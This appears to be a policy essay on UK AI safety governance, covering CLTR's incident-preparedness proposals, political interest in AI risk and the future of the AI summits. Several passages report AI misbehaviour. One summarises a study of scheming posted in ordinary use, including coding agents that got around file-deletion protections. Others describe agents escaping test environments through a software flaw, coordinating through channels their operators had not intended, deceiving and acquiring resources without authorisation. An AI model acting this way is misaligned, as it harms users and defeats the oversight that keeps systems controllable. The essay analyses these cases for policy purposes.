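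Evidence can still help persuade people who doubt the risk is real. Much of what researchers know about AI systems deceiving people comes from experiments, and critics complain that some of these push models into behaving badly. According to Longterm Wiki, CLTR published a paper in February 2026 on loss of control, where AI systems operate outside human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) then reported the results of a search for AI systems behaving badly in ordinary use.

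They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or users want. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an AI agent openly ignoring an instruction. They searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. They found 3.39 million such posts from between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded almost 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest out of nine, and 895 got at least a five. To get a five, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that was more plausibly explained by something like scheming than by an ordinary mistake.

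After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. There were 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. The number of posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject doesn't explain the increase.

To check the scoring, two experts marked 52 posts by hand. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and the model's scores agreed with their consensus at 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is a good result, but 52 posts are too few to reveal a small rate of false alarms, which would matter here because fewer than one in 200 of the screened posts scored five or more. If the model had wrongly given just one in 400 screened posts such a score, about half of the 895 would be mistakes. These errors should grow roughly in line with the number of posts, so they probably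 don't explain a fivefold rise. Heavier use of AI agents might explain it, and the volume of online discussion is a poor measure of that use.

None of the incidents was catastrophic. In some, coding agents got around protections against deleting files, and users lost important work. The paper is good evidence that misbehaviour seen in laboratories also happens outside them, but weaker evidence that a given system is more likely to misbehave than it was six months earlier.

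Shaffer Shane and his colleagues also criticise databases built from news reports, the source of CLTR's own figure of 10,000 incidents in 2024. Journalists favour unusual or emotive cases, and entries can take months to appear. Even the EU's AI Act gives companies 2 to 15 days to report a serious incident, while officials handling an emergency might need the information within hours or minutes.

### Measures with a second purpose

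Whittlestone next suggests taking the current level of interest as fixed and proposing policies that reduce AI risk while also serving another aim. She says a policy must "genuinely" serve the other aim, and warns against "shoehorn[ing] in" safety measures under false pretences. That would be dishonest, and a minister who found out would have good reason to distrust the next proposal. A fair test is whether the policy would still be worth adopting if the extreme risks turned out to be small. She gives three examples.

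The first is technology that defends against AI risks, an approach known as defensive accelerationism. For example, a government could support the use of AI in vaccine development, which might protect people from a pathogen designed with AI. This should appeal to ministers who want growth and innovation, and vaccines are useful anyway. But defensive technology mostly helps against misuse, and a vaccine does nothing about a model that escapes its developer's control.

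She also suggests improving government's ability to monitor AI, as AISI does. Officials who understand new models can spot commercial uses and threats to national security earlier. But a government interested mainly in growth might pay to find promising applications and see less reason to fund difficult tests for deception.

Her last example, crisis preparedness, passes the test most easily. AI could make cyberattacks on power or water supplies more frequent and more severe, and a government would want to be ready for that whatever it thinks about extreme risks. Preparation also requires less agreement about the future, because emergency plans can cover several possibilities at once. The House of Lords Library notes that policymakers are highly uncertain about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control.

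CLTR had already set out what such preparation would involve in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025 to coincide with the Labour Party's conference. The paper contains 34 proposals that CLTR hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill, TIME reported. CLTR called the voluntary commitments Britain still relied on "imperfect and fragile", according to the summary Whittaker published.

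CLTR modelled its proposals on Britain's approach to biological security. Government would first get access to information about threats from frontier AI, so that it could assess risks and plan for different scenarios. Government and companies would then take proportionate steps to prevent known threats, and regularly rehearse their response to an incident, with the leading AI companies taking part. If an incident happened, ministers would have emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. CLTR also wanted the government to publish a national AI security strategy. It cited COVID-19 as a reason to prepare for unlikely but very damaging events.

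Shaffer Shane, who wrote the paper, told TIME that without new powers the government might be "scrambling to find levers" in laws that are 20 or 50 years old. He said emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". In 2023 CLTR's staff wanted government to explore licensing frontier AI developers. The 2025 paper still aims partly at prevention, but the emphasis has moved from keeping dangerous models off the market to coping with what they do. Policies that burden powerful companies rarely serve another popular aim, so anyone who follows this course will tend to drop them.

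Jurisdiction limits the emergency powers too. Britain could restrict domestic access to a model, but it would struggle to make a company in California hand over its records within hours.

### What happened when interest returned

Whittlestone also advises campaigners to accept that political interest rises and falls, and to have policies ready for when it rises. They could draft regulation that has no chance today but might pass then. She thought interest could rise "in the coming months", perhaps because of a striking new capability or a high-profile failure. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) goes further, suggesting that rapid global progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chatham House wants governments to prepare diplomatic back-channels, like the Cold War "red phones", and better ways for companies to share what they know.

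Such plans depend on an incident serious enough to get attention but not so serious that it overwhelms the response, and on ministers drawing the lesson the campaigners have prepared for.

In February 2026, the British government still showed little urgency. A parliamentary question asked whether loss of control would appear in the next National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies the country prepares for. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge. Jarvis did not promise to add it as an emergency.

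That summer AI agents broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. In one, an agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape. In another, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not intended. Narayan added that existing security practices, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

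The American Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* focused more on the models' behaviour, including deception and unauthorised acquisition of resources. Both accounts can be right, since better isolation would have contained the agents without stopping them from trying to escape. The emphasis matters for policy because a minister who sees a security lapse will want stronger cybersecurity, while one who sees a problem with the models may want to restrict their developers.

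On 12 October the government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would also look at ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. In 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had asked for a firmer measure, "red lines" around critical infrastructure where nobody should use autonomous agents. CLTR had also asked for incident reporting in the past, but the government had not decided who would have to report. It planned to work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would carry out the measures.

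A month later the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Several correspond to measures CLTR had asked for in September 2025. Companies still had no general duty to report incidents, the government lacked the power to halt a model's deployment, and AISI's access to models before release depended on voluntary cooperation. The overlap shows that CLTR's main proposals had still not been adopted, though not that the committee took its ideas from CLTR.

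Whittlestone was therefore right that interest could return quickly, at least in Britain. The break-ins alone may not have brought it back. Andy Burnham had recently become prime minister, but in July Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) were still arguing that backing British excellence was compatible with his stated priority of helping local communities. That suggests a new government would not have been enough by itself. Narayan also mentioned recent warnings from AI companies and their employees when he explained the government's concern in a speech that October.

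Before the summer, some MPs had proposed an amendment to the cyber bill. It would let ministers shut down data centres in an AI emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The text, published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, calls these "last-resort powers". CLTR's proposals would give ministers less drastic options, such as demanding information or restricting one model.

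Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto, as oliritchie recalled in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. By October Narayan was promising to legislate "wherever necessary", but *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go. Ministers need to settle that before a blueprint can help.

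### Where the international work should go

Whittlestone's article contains no plan for repairing the AI summits. CLTR returned to Britain's international role in its December 2025 report, *Securing a seat at the table*, but it has made no known public statement on the fourth summit, which India hosted in February 2026.

Others disagreed about whether the summits were still the right place for this work. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the Paris summit, argued in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that trying to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals would be a mistake. He thought that covering extreme risks, economic growth and social harms in one meeting would set their supporters against one another and produce weak results on all three. He wanted separate processes for security risks, run with technical and security experts and limited to the most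 advanced models. Britain and the United States would test models together and later bring in allies. China might cooperate on keeping powerful models away from criminals, since all three countries have extensive digital infrastructure to protect. He also expected Washington to accept this more readily than broad regulation.

The Oxford proposal, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, would keep the summits and give them a more formal structure. It credits their format and regular schedule with producing the Bletchley Declaration and the companies' promises in Seoul. Its first version, published a week before the Paris summit, recommended changes to how the series chooses hosts, participants and agendas, how often it meets, and who runs it between meetings.

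The two proposals rest on different explanations of what went wrong. A permanent secretariat would help if safety dropped off the agenda because each host could choose a new theme, but much less if powerful governments did not want to discuss it. RUSI cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted the Paris statement not mention existential risk, and no secretariat could have overruled that. Technical cooperation has also held up better than the summit texts. In October 2026 AISI was evaluating the latest models after working with their developers and the US government.

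Work on risk thresholds has gone less well. Two and a half years after Seoul, the Commons committee listed the lack of thresholds as one of its ten gaps. Ó hÉigeartaigh's approach is better for testing, but politicians still need to meet somewhere to agree on thresholds.

The next opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, said that AI would be a central focus of the presidency, and the Commons committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety that year. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, but warns that Britain will need both the United States and China. As host, Britain will have about as much influence over the agenda as France had in Paris,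 where the United States refused to sign the summit statement.
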